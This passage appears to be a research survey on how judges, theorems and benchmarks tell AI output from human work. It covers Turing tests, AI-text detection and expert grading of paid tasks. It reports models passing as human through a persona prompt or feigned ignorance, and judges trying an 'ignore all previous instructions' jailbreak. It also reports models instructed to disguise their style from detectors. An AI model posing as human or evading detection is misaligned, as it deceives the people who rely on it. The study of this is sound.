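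It is also much harder for a program to pass when the judge has oracle access. Halving $\varepsilon$ makes the required program about four times as large with sample access, but with oracle access the required size can grow exponentially as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Dwork and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable if counting such groups is as hard as computer scientists believe. They argue that auditors of risk predictions, such as those courts use, should therefore at least be able to query the program.

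A program can pass and still be wrong about every patient. Suppose half the patients survive, and their files contain enough information to determine which half, but no efficient algorithm can extract it. A program that gives every patient a 50 per cent chance of survival then passes against every efficient judge. The board has the evidence it needs, unlike the judge of the reports on cracked welds, but using it takes too much computation. The program would fail as soon as a new scan made the difference between the two groups easy to see.

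### What next-token training can guarantee

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a result like Yao's for language models. It shows that a model trained only to predict the next token can produce longer passages that no judge of limited size can reliably identify as machine-written.

The judge reads the beginning of a real document and then $k$ more tokens, and must identify whether those tokens come from the same document or from the model. Its advantage is averaged over all the places where the $k$ tokens could start. Both judge and model are recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and store information from earlier text in a working memory. The theorem covers every judge with at most $\ell$ nodes and a limited running time.

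The proof shows that a judge who can detect a model can also be used to improve it. For example, the program that looks for "in addition" has an advantage of 0.1. Suppose the probability of every passage containing the phrase is multiplied by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. The phrase then appears in about 28 per cent of the model's passages instead of 30, and the model's loss falls by about 0.009 nats per passage. In general, a judge with advantage $\alpha$ can be used to reduce the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ nats per token.

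The improved model is somewhat larger, because it has to contain a copy of the judge. If no slightly larger model has a noticeably lower loss, no judge of that size can have a large advantage. Developers therefore don't need to find the judge, or even know what it looks for.

Cao and Vempala turn this into a training procedure:

1. Pick a model size at random from a large range, and find the model of that size with the lowest loss.
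2. Do the same for a slightly larger size.
3. If the loss falls by less than $\varepsilon^2/4k$ per token, keep the smaller model. Otherwise move up a size and repeat.

For passages of 100 tokens and an advantage of at most 0.1, the threshold is 0.000025 nats per token. The loss can fall by that much only a limited number of times, because it starts at a finite value and can't go below zero. So if the range of sizes is large enough, at least 90 per cent of the time the procedure needs to try only two sizes.

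Cao and Vempala's theorem covers only judges of limited size. It requires that the model's loss has almost stopped falling as the model grows, even if the loss is still well above the entropy of human text. Pinsker's inequality covers every possible judge, but to limit their advantage to 0.1 on 100 tokens, it requires the loss to be within 0.0002 nats per token of that entropy.

The required model size is

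$$O\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon^4}(\ell + k)\right).$$

Doubling the length of the passage makes the required model size four to eight times as large, and halving the permitted advantage makes it sixteen times as large. The length of the whole document doesn't affect the required size. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so a developer can't use it to calculate how large a real model has to be.

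A bigger problem is running time. The improved model in the proof has to consider every possible passage of $k$ tokens before it writes the first token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and passages of 100 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible passages. The network can stay small because it reuses the same nodes, but it would take too long for anyone to run.

Some of this difficulty is probably unavoidable. Cao and Vempala give the example of texts that list the prime factors of a large random number. A judge can quickly multiply the factors and check that they are prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. A small, fast judge can therefore detect any model that can't factor large numbers. A client may likewise be able to check an answer that neither she nor the model could have found.

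The theorem also assumes that training finds the model with the lowest possible loss on the true distribution of documents. Developers have a finite number of documents and use training methods that may not find the best model. Most language models today are transformers, which process text differently from recurrent networks. The theorem also does not cover reinforcement learning or sampling settings, which change a model's output after pretraining.

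Even if all its assumptions held, the theorem would not guarantee that a whole bridge report passes. The judge always starts with text from a real document, but a model writing a whole report soon has to continue its own text. A report of 23,000 tokens contains 230 passages of 100 tokens, and an advantage of up to 0.1 on each could add up to certain detection. The theorem also doesn't rule out rare but dangerous mistakes. A model that is indistinguishable at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ can make one in every thousand passages, or about one every four reports, because recognising every such mistake gives a judge an advantage of at most 0.001.

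### Judges that learn

Developers can also train a judge. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs two neural networks, a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish those images from real ones. Developers use the discriminator's outputs to improve the generator, and training continues until the discriminator is little more accurate than chance.

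If the discriminator could be any function, the best one would give each image $x$ a score of $p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probability densities of real and generated images. An ideal judge who started at even odds would assign the same probability to the image being real. If this discriminator could do no better than chance, the generator would have matched the distribution of real images exactly.

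Real discriminators, however, have limited size. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves that a generator can fool every discriminator with $P$ parameters while producing only a limited number of different images. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $P/\varepsilon^2$ images are enough to keep any such discriminator's advantage below $\varepsilon$. For a million parameters and an advantage of 0.1, that is around a hundred million images, a tiny fraction of the possible photographs of faces.

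An opinion poll works for a similar reason. A random sample of a few thousand people gives roughly the right answer to one question about a whole country, and a larger sample does the same for a long list of questions. Each discriminator is like one question, and the number of parameters in a discriminator limits how many substantially different questions there are. Every discriminator of a given size therefore gives a large enough sample of real images almost the same average score as it gives all real images. Showing the discriminator more examples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

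Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether this happens in practice. They used the birthday paradox, in which a group of 23 people has an even chance that two share a birthday. Similarly, if a generator can produce $N$ equally likely images, a duplicate becomes likely after roughly $\sqrt{N}$ of them. They generated batches of faces, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each, and checked those pairs by eye for duplicates.

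For two kinds of GAN, a batch of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that the generators produced only about 160,000 different faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs they were trained on. A third kind needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million different faces. The duplicates didn't closely match any training photograph, so the generators weren't simply copying. In a rough test, variety increased almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off.

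These are old systems, and Arora and Zhang could not get conclusive results for images of bedrooms. But by comparing many images with each other, their method found a fault that the discriminators had missed. A city that orders reports on 500 bridges could likewise compare the reports and discover that the model keeps describing the same few patterns of damage, even if each report looks convincing by itself.

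### Replacing the human judge

In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020), Hernández-Orallo argues that machines should replace human judges in most tests of AI. People can get better at judging with practice, but he expects their limited ability and motivation to eventually stop them improving. They also readily see understanding where there is none. He thinks people will increasingly struggle to invent suitable questions and check the answers as AI systems take on harder tasks.

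How much a judge's limits matter depends on the task. A theorem may be hard to think of and harder to prove, but its proof can be easy to check. Checking a translation of a poem takes skill and judgement. Hernández-Orallo uses the term "cognitive-judge problem" for the failure to separate the work of setting, solving and checking a task.

Hernández-Orallo proposes two kinds of test with machine judges. In the first, which he calls Turing testing, the judge questions a person and an imitator, chooses each question in light of earlier answers, and learns from its mistakes. In the second, adversarial testing, the judge looks for the questions that reveal most about a system's ability, which are usually ones the system has about an even chance of getting right. This test has no human to imitate. Hernández-Orallo prefers to drop the human comparison wherever possible. He says it would be absurd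 to aim for self-driving cars that drive like the average person when we could measure accidents and pollution instead.

Adversarial testing suits work with measurable results, such as a bridge's load limit, but it is harder to apply when the only measure of success is another judge's opinion. A language model acting as judge may also favour text like its own. Suppose a model assigns heads a probability of 70 per cent and produces heads at that rate, while a human's coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The model's average surprise is 0.61 nats for its own throws and 0.70 for the human's. If it rates less surprising text as better, it will give its own text the higher score. Feedback can correct this bias when someone knows the right answer, but feedback from a similar model may reinforce it.

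It also isn't clear how capable the judge has to be. Hernández-Orallo points out that people can recognise a good musician without being able to play, so a machine might be able to test abilities it lacks. He leaves open whether a machine that does not think could reliably tell whether another one does.

### Clients outside the class

A guarantee against one class of judge does not cover a client outside that class. A model may pass against every small network that reads one report at a time, but fail when a client compares several reports, asks about an unusual load or measures the bridge herself. Passing a stricter audit helps only if the audit allows for everything the client might do.

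Arora and colleagues suggest that if the part of the brain that processes images works like a neural network of moderate size, a GAN could produce images that look real to people without learning the true distribution. But nobody has measured how large a network would have to be to notice everything that a human client, such as an experienced bridge engineer, notices. An employer therefore can't choose a value of $\ell$ in Cao and Vempala's theorem and be confident that it covers such a client.

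## How well real judges tell people from models

Several research groups have measured how often people and programs correctly identify a model. Their results range from worse than guessing to nearly perfect.

### Typical judges and the persona prompt

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge exchange typed messages with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was the person. Participants took turns as the judge and as the person being judged. They were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nobody earned more for a right answer. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, which lasted up to five minutes each and had a median of eight messages.

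The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B with two prompts. In the short one, they told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some recent news and facts about the game. The longer one added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included Eliza and an older model, GPT-4o, which got the short prompt. The table shows how often judges picked each program as the human.

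| Program | Student judges | Prolific judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |
| Eliza | 18% | 27% |

GPT-4.5 passed comfortably with the persona, but without it the model did not do significantly better than Eliza. A model that fails with one prompt might therefore pass with another. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

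An employer can learn little about work from these passes. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged someone human for not knowing something that any AI should know. A model can therefore improve its chances of passing by appearing ignorant, much as the wrong sum helps in Turing's sample exchange.

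The students identified the programs more often than the Prolific judges did. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with the people they questioned, and could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. An engineer telling a model's report from a close colleague's may have a similar advantage.

### Worse than guessing

Across both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73 per cent of the time, so they identified the real person only 27 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right about half the time. The conversations therefore clearly contained evidence of which partner was the model, but the judges misread it.

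GPT-4.5's conversations were distinguishable from a person's, so one could say it failed. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, and some would win most of their games against other people. That is true, but it makes GPT-4.5 comparable to an unusually convincing person rather than a typical one. They add that the human participants might have done just as well if they had also been told to play a slangy 19-year-old.

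Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that judges should never do worse than 50 per cent in a correctly run test. This would be right for an ideal judge, but a real judge compares each partner with her idea of how people and AI behave, which may be wrong. If she expects AI to be polite and formal, a slangy model will seem more human to her than a person who writes carefully. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges picked Eliza as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

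Rahimov and colleagues also object that participants switched between judging and being judged, that no quiz checked whether they understood the rules, and that nearly a quarter of the verdicts on Eliza were wrong. These criticisms are fair, but confused or careless judges would bring accuracy closer to 50 per cent, so confusion and carelessness can't explain why it fell to 27 per cent.

### More time, more money and better questions

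Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 people from Prolific, and every conversation lasted 15 minutes. Across the 396 games, the median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they gave the same persona to GPT-5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMA in 56 per cent and Eliza in 17 per cent. Prolific judges had picked LLaMA in 65 per cent of the shorter games, but chance could easily explain the difference.

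Typical judges apparently gained little from the extra ten minutes, perhaps because they didn't know what to look for, though an ideal judge would have gained a lot.

Rahimov and colleagues compared a simple test with an enhanced one that changed several conditions at once. In the simple test, people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chatted with one partner for two minutes and received 50 cents. In the enhanced test, judges had to pass a quiz before chatting with a person and a model side by side for five minutes. The judge and the human partner each earned another 50 cents if the judge was right. Judges did better in the enhanced test, and a model that could pass the simple test failed the enhanced one.

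This doesn't show whether the money, the time, the quiz or the side-by-side comparison made the difference. The partner in the simple test was always an AI, so a person who suspected everyone would have scored 100 per cent. The two scores therefore don't measure quite the same skill.

Rahimov and colleagues also describe two tests in which judges did much better. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97 per cent of the time. Restrepo's judges had about seven minutes on WhatsApp and identified ChatGPT-4 in nine conversations out of ten. The extra time may have helped the judges, but both models were older than GPT-4.5, and a different prompt might have produced very different results.

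Better questions may help more than extra time. In the five-minute games, judges were right most often when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, such as telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a great deal of text about being in love and feeling the wind on one's face.

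### Judges who know the subject

In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY, a program that simulated a patient with paranoia. According to History of Information's *Kenneth Colby Develops PARRY*, it used a crude model of the patient's beliefs, in which each idea was accepted, rejected or neutral. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) reports that neither psychiatrists nor computer scientists could tell the program from real patients.

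In another test of PARRY, ten psychiatrists each interviewed the program and a real patient through a terminal, for 30 to 60 minutes at a time. Five correctly identified the program, which is what guessing would give on average. With only ten verdicts, though, the result is consistent with psychiatrists being right anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent of the time.

PARRY also had an advantage because it simulated a paranoid patient. If a program answers a question about the weather with an accusation, the psychiatrist may put it down to paranoia when the program has failed to parse the question. GPT-4.5's persona may have helped in a similar way, since judges are unlikely to expect long, careful answers from an introverted teenager.

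In recent studies, subject experts have mostly done little better than chance at telling AI text from human text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognise AI-generated text, images or voices. The table gives some of the results for experts who judged texts from their own field.

| Judges | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
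| 20 oral and maxillofacial surgeons | Research manuscripts of about 2,500 words | Right 54% of the time |
| 17 medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | Right 56% of the time |
| 63 university lecturers | Excerpts resembling academic theses | Right for 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones |
| 20 university language instructors | English–Arabic translations | Recognised 28% of machine translations |
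| 2 raters of physical therapy applicants | Personal statements | Recognised 97% and 99% of AI statements |
| 2 expert poets | Poetry | Both recognised the AI poem |

The surgeons had a whole manuscript to read, which is about as much of an expert's work as many clients ever see. They are trained to notice a wrong dose or a badly designed trial. If the manuscript contains no such mistakes, or only ones that colleagues also make, they have little to help them tell whether a person or a model wrote it. A bridge engineer would have the same difficulty with a report whose calculations were correct.

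Ramos concludes that people are generally unreliable at recognising AI content. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above chance. But Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges, ignoring how many texts each one read. By this method, if two judges are always right, their true accuracy could still be anywhere between 34 and 100 per cent, so no study with two judges could count as above chance. These two raters evidently could recognise AI statements, and the method is too strict for testing that, though it is reasonable for deciding what surgeons in general can do.

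The language instructors' 28 per cent is hard to interpret for a different reason. It covers only the machine translations. Someone who thought a person had written every translation would have scored zero on those and 100 per cent on the human translations.

In another study in the review, twenty-one women had typed conversations with an experimenter or an AI. They correctly identified their partner as human or AI 85 per cent of the time when they knew beforehand that it might be an AI, and 52 per cent of the time when they didn't. Most clients read reports without wondering who wrote them, so a test that warns its judges may overstate how often clients would notice that an AI wrote one.

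### Judges who know how AI writes

Before ChatGPT, studies such as *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), by Elizabeth Clark and colleagues, found that untrained readers couldn't reliably recognise machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, looked for readers who could. They paid freelancers a flat \$2 per text to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers, magazines and the Associated Press, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The freelancers received no training or feedback.

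GPT-4o wrote 30 of the 60 articles in the first batch. Four freelancers who didn't use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, recognised 57 per cent of the AI articles but also mistook about 52 per cent of the human ones for AI, so they were right about 52 per cent of the time. Five who often used models for writing recognised 93 per cent of the AI articles and mistook 3 or 4 per cent of the human ones for AI.

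Both groups were confident. The first averaged 4.03 on a five-point scale and the second 4.39, so an employer couldn't have picked the good judges by asking how sure they were. Judges in the first group took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the opposite was true. The second group knew which words GPT-4o overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial".

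Russell and colleagues found this skill by chance, when one of their first five freelancers got almost everything right. They then looked for four more with similar experience, and all four did nearly as well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But nine people are a small sample. The good judges used models for work such as editing and copywriting, so they may also have been unusually attentive readers.

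The five judges then assessed four more batches, with articles by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased articles by GPT-4o, and articles by OpenAI's o1-pro with and without instructions to hide its style. Those instructions included a list of the clues the judges looked for, which Russell and colleagues had paid them to write. The judges' majority verdict was still wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

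Individually, the judges were right about 91 per cent of the time. If five such judges make mistakes independently, the majority is wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time, or on two articles in 300. The actual majority vote did slightly better, probably because the judges noticed different things. One looked for names that models favour (Emily or Sarah appeared in 63 per cent of GPT-4o's articles), another considered whether quotations sounded natural, and others relied on grammar or on how specific the details were.

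Jones and Bergen, by contrast, found that people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at identifying them. The two results are compatible. Some of Russell and colleagues' weak judges also used chatbots, just not for writing, so regularly editing a chatbot's writing may help more than using chatbots often. An article also contains much more text than a five-minute chat with messages limited to 300 characters, and the chat persona was meant to hide the style that editors learn to recognise.

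The gap between the two groups of freelancers is a problem for any forecast that uses a single slowdown factor for human judges. The formula $\Phi(\sqrt{nD/2})$, which relates an inattentive judge's accuracy to the evidence she uses, implies that the good judges used about 5 nats of evidence per article. Allowing for chance, the weak judges' true accuracy might have been as high as 59 per cent, which corresponds to only 0.1 nats. Their slowdown factor would then be about 50 times the good judges'. By comparison, the 15th and 85th percentiles of Epoch's polled range differ by only a factor of 29. The formula is rough here, because one use of the word "testament" can carry a lot of evidence, but the difference between the groups is too large for that to matter much.

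### Interrogators, readers and language models as judges

In theory, a judge who asks questions has an advantage over someone who only reads the answers. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had 109 students each read 50 of 500 transcripts from earlier Turing tests. The original interrogators had been right 64.8 per cent of the time, and the students were right 48.6 per cent of the time. But the experimenters had recruited the interrogators through social media, so differences between the two groups of people may explain the gap.

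In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones repeated the comparison with interrogators and readers from the same student population. The interrogators chatted with one partner for up to five minutes and received course credit. Fifty other students then read 50 transcripts each, and GPT-4o judged the same transcripts. This time, the difference between interrogators and readers wasn't statistically significant.

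| Judge | Right about people | Right about AI | Right overall | With equal numbers of people and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogators | 71% | 60% | 64% | 65.5% |
| Readers | 73% | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 25% | 49% | 58.5% |

The last column is needed because 395 of the 616 conversations were with an AI. A judge who always answered "AI" would have been right 64 per cent of the time, as often as the interrogators were. GPT-4o usually answered "human", which greatly lowered its score in this sample. If half the conversations had been with people, it would have done better than chance but still worse than the students.

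These results don't show that questions are useless, because the readers saw both the questions and the answers. They missed only the chance to choose the questions and to see how quickly the answers came. Choosing the questions seems to help little when the person asking doesn't know what to ask, but it may help much more when, for example, a client knows which load case her bridge depends on.

The experiments also differ on whether practice helps. Readers in the first got slightly better over their 50 transcripts, even though nobody told them whether they were right, but readers in the second didn't improve. Without feedback, a reader who starts out associating slang with people may just get more used to making that mistake.

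Newer language models are better judges. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) asked various judges to pick which of two conversations was with a person and not a program, using 557 pairs from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original human judges had been right 54.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 75.9 per cent. GPTZero, a commercial detector, reached 89.4 per cent when it saw only the partners' side of each conversation.

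The human judges did little better than guessing, but the messages contained enough evidence for software to be right nine times in ten. Fooling typical judges is therefore weak evidence that a model's output resembles a person's.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the humans, who had to think of questions under a time limit. The software read transcripts in which someone had already asked questions to expose the machine. GPTZero also benefited from having two conversations to compare. On single conversations it was right 77.4 per cent of the time. If its scores for people and for programs follow bell curves of the same width, that accuracy should rise to about 86 per cent on pairs. The format of the test therefore probably accounts for most of the difference between 77 and 89 per cent.

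One detector, DetectGPT, was right 46.3 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. It measures how much less probable a passage becomes when a program rewords it slightly, and Hager and colleagues calculated those probabilities with a small language model of 125 million parameters. They also trained another small language model on labelled examples from the same set, and it classified 78.5 per cent of unseen conversations correctly. This suggests that feedback could help people too, but the human judges got none.

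The persona affected the language models much as it affected people:

| Judge | AI without persona | AI with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Original human judges | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero did about equally well with and without the persona. It relies on statistical patterns that remain when a model writes in slang. But it identified Eliza only 59 per cent of the time, while both language models identified Eliza every time. Eliza's replies are obviously mechanical, but their statistical patterns differ from those of a language model.

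GPTZero can also miss text written by a language model, especially when the model tries to disguise it. In Russell and colleagues' tests, it recognised every article by GPT-4o but only 77 per cent of those by o1-pro, and 47 per cent when o1-pro had the list of clues to avoid. Another commercial detector, Pangram, still recognised at least 90 per cent of the disguised articles. Testing whether a model is detectable therefore requires several detectors and several methods of disguise.

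### Writers who expect a detector

A person often edits the model's text before anyone judges it, and may try to make it look human. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces about remote work with the help of a chatbot. Twelve of them saw a warning that an AI detection tool would scan their text. Then 251 judges compared 1,999 pairs of pieces, each with one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the one "written by a human".

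Judges picked the warned writer's piece 54.1 per cent of the time. At most, this suggests that the warning made people submit text that seemed slightly more human. It doesn't measure how well people recognise AI, because both groups of writers used the chatbot and most pieces copied its text almost word for word.

Even that is doubtful. Tabach calculates that chance would produce such a large difference only about once in 4,000 experiments, but this treats all 1,999 comparisons as independent, although they involved just 41 pieces of writing. One or two warned writers who happened to have a more natural style could have produced the whole difference, and Tabach found no measurable difference between the two groups' texts. Recruiting more writers would settle the question better than recruiting more judges.

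### When the model changes

Most of these results concern models that developers have since replaced, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. The newest model people judged in these experiments is GPT-5, from 2025. *Inverse Turing Bench* includes 2026 models, but only as judges of conversations with older ones. Hager and colleagues warn that these judges may have been trained on text by the older models, which would make those models easier for them to recognise than models of their own generation.

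A judge's skill can go out of date quickly. One of Russell and colleagues' five good judges recognised at least 87 per cent of the AI articles in each of the first three batches. The next batch came from o1-pro, which used more contractions and informal phrases. The judge took these as signs of a human writer and recognised only 5 of its 30 articles, then none of the 30 in the following batch. Another judge relied on words that ChatGPT overuses. With Claude's articles, that judge missed a fifth of the AI texts and mistook nearly a third of the human ones for AI. An employer who relies on someone to spot AI writing should retest that person with known examples whenever a new model comes into use.

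## Expert graders, clients and employers as judges of the work

In most evaluations of whether AI can do paid work, judges decide whether the model's work is as good as a professional's, or whether a client would accept it. They aren't asked who made it. Their verdicts vary as much as the detection results did. In 2026, people judged the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be at least as good as a professional's 85 per cent of the time in one test and 6 per cent of the time in another.

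### Blind comparison by people in the occupation

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that OpenAI built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. These occupations are done mostly on a computer and account for a large share of wages in the biggest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work that took a professional about seven hours on average. Examples in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) include an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer preparing a quote for a client, and a supervisor at a private investigation firm turning two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

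For each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, an expert grader from the task's occupation sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranks the work. A comparison takes over an hour on average. In the main experiment, each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style alone, so prejudice for or against AI could still affect a grader's judgment.

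In the original results, from October 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Because a tie counts as a pass, two equally good workers would each score above 50 per cent, so Opus 4.1 was more than 2.4 points below parity. When Brand and Burnham wrote in February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score of 74 per cent, winning 60 per cent of its comparisons and tying 14 per cent. With that many ties, two equally good workers would each win 43 per cent of the time and score 57 per cent.

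Newer models are well past that point. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives scores of 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI runs the test and sells some of the models in it. Brand and Burnham note that, for tests after the original study, OpenAI hasn't said how many graders judged each piece of work.

Graders agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and each grader finds it equally often, each must be right about 82 per cent of the time, since $0.82^2 + 0.18^2 \approx 0.71$. A model whose work was always better would score only about 82 per cent with such graders. GPT-5.5 has scored higher, partly because its score includes ties and perhaps because graders agree more when the difference is obvious. But small differences between high scores may be due as much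 to the graders as to the models.

Appearance strongly affects how graders judge the work. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the original models but lost mainly because of formatting errors, including black squares in over half of its PDF files. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to check its layouts and gave it better tools, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A client might also reject a bridge report full of black squares, but they are much easier to fix than a wrong load limit.

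Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look again at tasks GPT-5 had lost. About 29 per cent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23 per cent they preferred the model's version. In the remaining 48 per cent or so, they considered the model's work usable but weaker than the professional's. GPT-5's win rate was 39 per cent, so it lost at most 61 per cent of its comparisons. If all the work that won or tied was usable, a judge who asked only whether the work was good enough would have passed at least $1 - 0.61 \times 0.29$, or 82 per cent, of it.

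In the same ratings, experts called about 3 per cent of the losses catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. These losses make up to 2 per cent of all the work, and a win rate counts each one the same as a loss caused by an ugly slide.

### When a model may replace a grader

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so OpenAI also trained a model to grade the work. Its grades matched those of the human graders 66 per cent of the time, five percentage points less than the human graders agreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the model a full substitute for expert graders.

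How small would the gap have to be? Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a formal rule. An annotator is anyone who labels or grades items, and the rule compares the model with each human annotator in turn:

1. At least three people and the model grade the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. Leave out one person. On each item, check whether the model or that person agrees better with the people who remain. A draw counts in favour of both.
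3. Let $\rho_f$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and $\rho_h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether $\rho_f$ is significantly greater than $\rho_h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
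5. Repeat this for each person. The model may replace the annotators if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three engineers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and a model each accept or reject 100 bridge reports. On one report, Ana rejects, while Ben, Chloe and the model accept. When Ana is left out and compared with the model, the model does better because its decision matches both Ben's and Chloe's, while hers matches neither. When Ben is left out instead, he and the model tie because both their decisions match Chloe's but not Ana's.

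Ana disagrees with both of the other engineers on 12 of the 100 reports, Ben on 10 and Chloe on 2, and the model sides with the majority on all 24. All three engineers agree on the other 76 reports, but the model contradicts them on 18. Those 18 count against the model whichever engineer is left out.

| Left out | Engineer does better | Model does better | Draws | $\rho_h - \rho_f$ | $t$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
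| Ana | 18 | 12 | 70 | 0.06 | −2.56 | 0.006 |
| Ben | 18 | 10 | 72 | 0.08 | −2.28 | 0.012 |
| Chloe | 18 | 2 | 80 | 0.16 | −0.95 | 0.17 |

The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{(\rho_h - \rho_f) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of reports and $s$ the standard deviation of the difference from one report to the next. For Ana, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is $(0.06 - 0.20)/0.055$, or about −2.56. Because there are three tests, Calderon and colleagues' recommended correction lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.009 for the smallest p-value and 0.018 for the next. The model therefore wins against Ana and Ben but not Chloe, and with two wins out of three it passes.

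So a model can pass the test for replacing three engineers while disagreeing with their unanimous verdict on 18 reports in 100. It passes because of the allowance for its lower cost. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, it would fail against all three. Calderon and colleagues set the largest allowance, 0.2, for experts because they are the most expensive, but an employer who knows the harm a bad verdict on a bridge can do might want a much smaller one.

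The rule also measures whether a model agrees with the experts, not whether it is correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for verdicts like these, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score. If all three engineers overlook the same kind of crack, a model that notices it will lose points.

They tried the rule on ten sets of human annotations with six models, including GPT-4o. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was the set in which experts compared two chatbots' conversations, which is the closest of the ten to what GDPval's graders do. Results also varied within a task. Every model they tested on images of skin lesions passed on colour features but struggled with shape.

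*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to the common case where different people grade different items. It repeatedly draws panels of human graders, swaps one person in each for the model, and checks whether the panel's agreement falls by more than a set margin. On real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task. An employer therefore can't assume that a model that passes on one kind of work will pass on another.

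### The reasonable client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) uses projects that clients had already paid for. Most of the 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers their old briefs, input files and finished work. The projects include animations, product designs, floor plans, music and data analysis. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours and cost the client \$633, though half took less than 12 hours.

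The evaluators are trained workers and subject experts. They see the brief, the input files, the freelancer's work and the AI's, and they know which one is the reference. Mazeika and colleagues tell them to think like "a reasonable client" and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's work is not as good as the freelancer's, or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
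2. It meets the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
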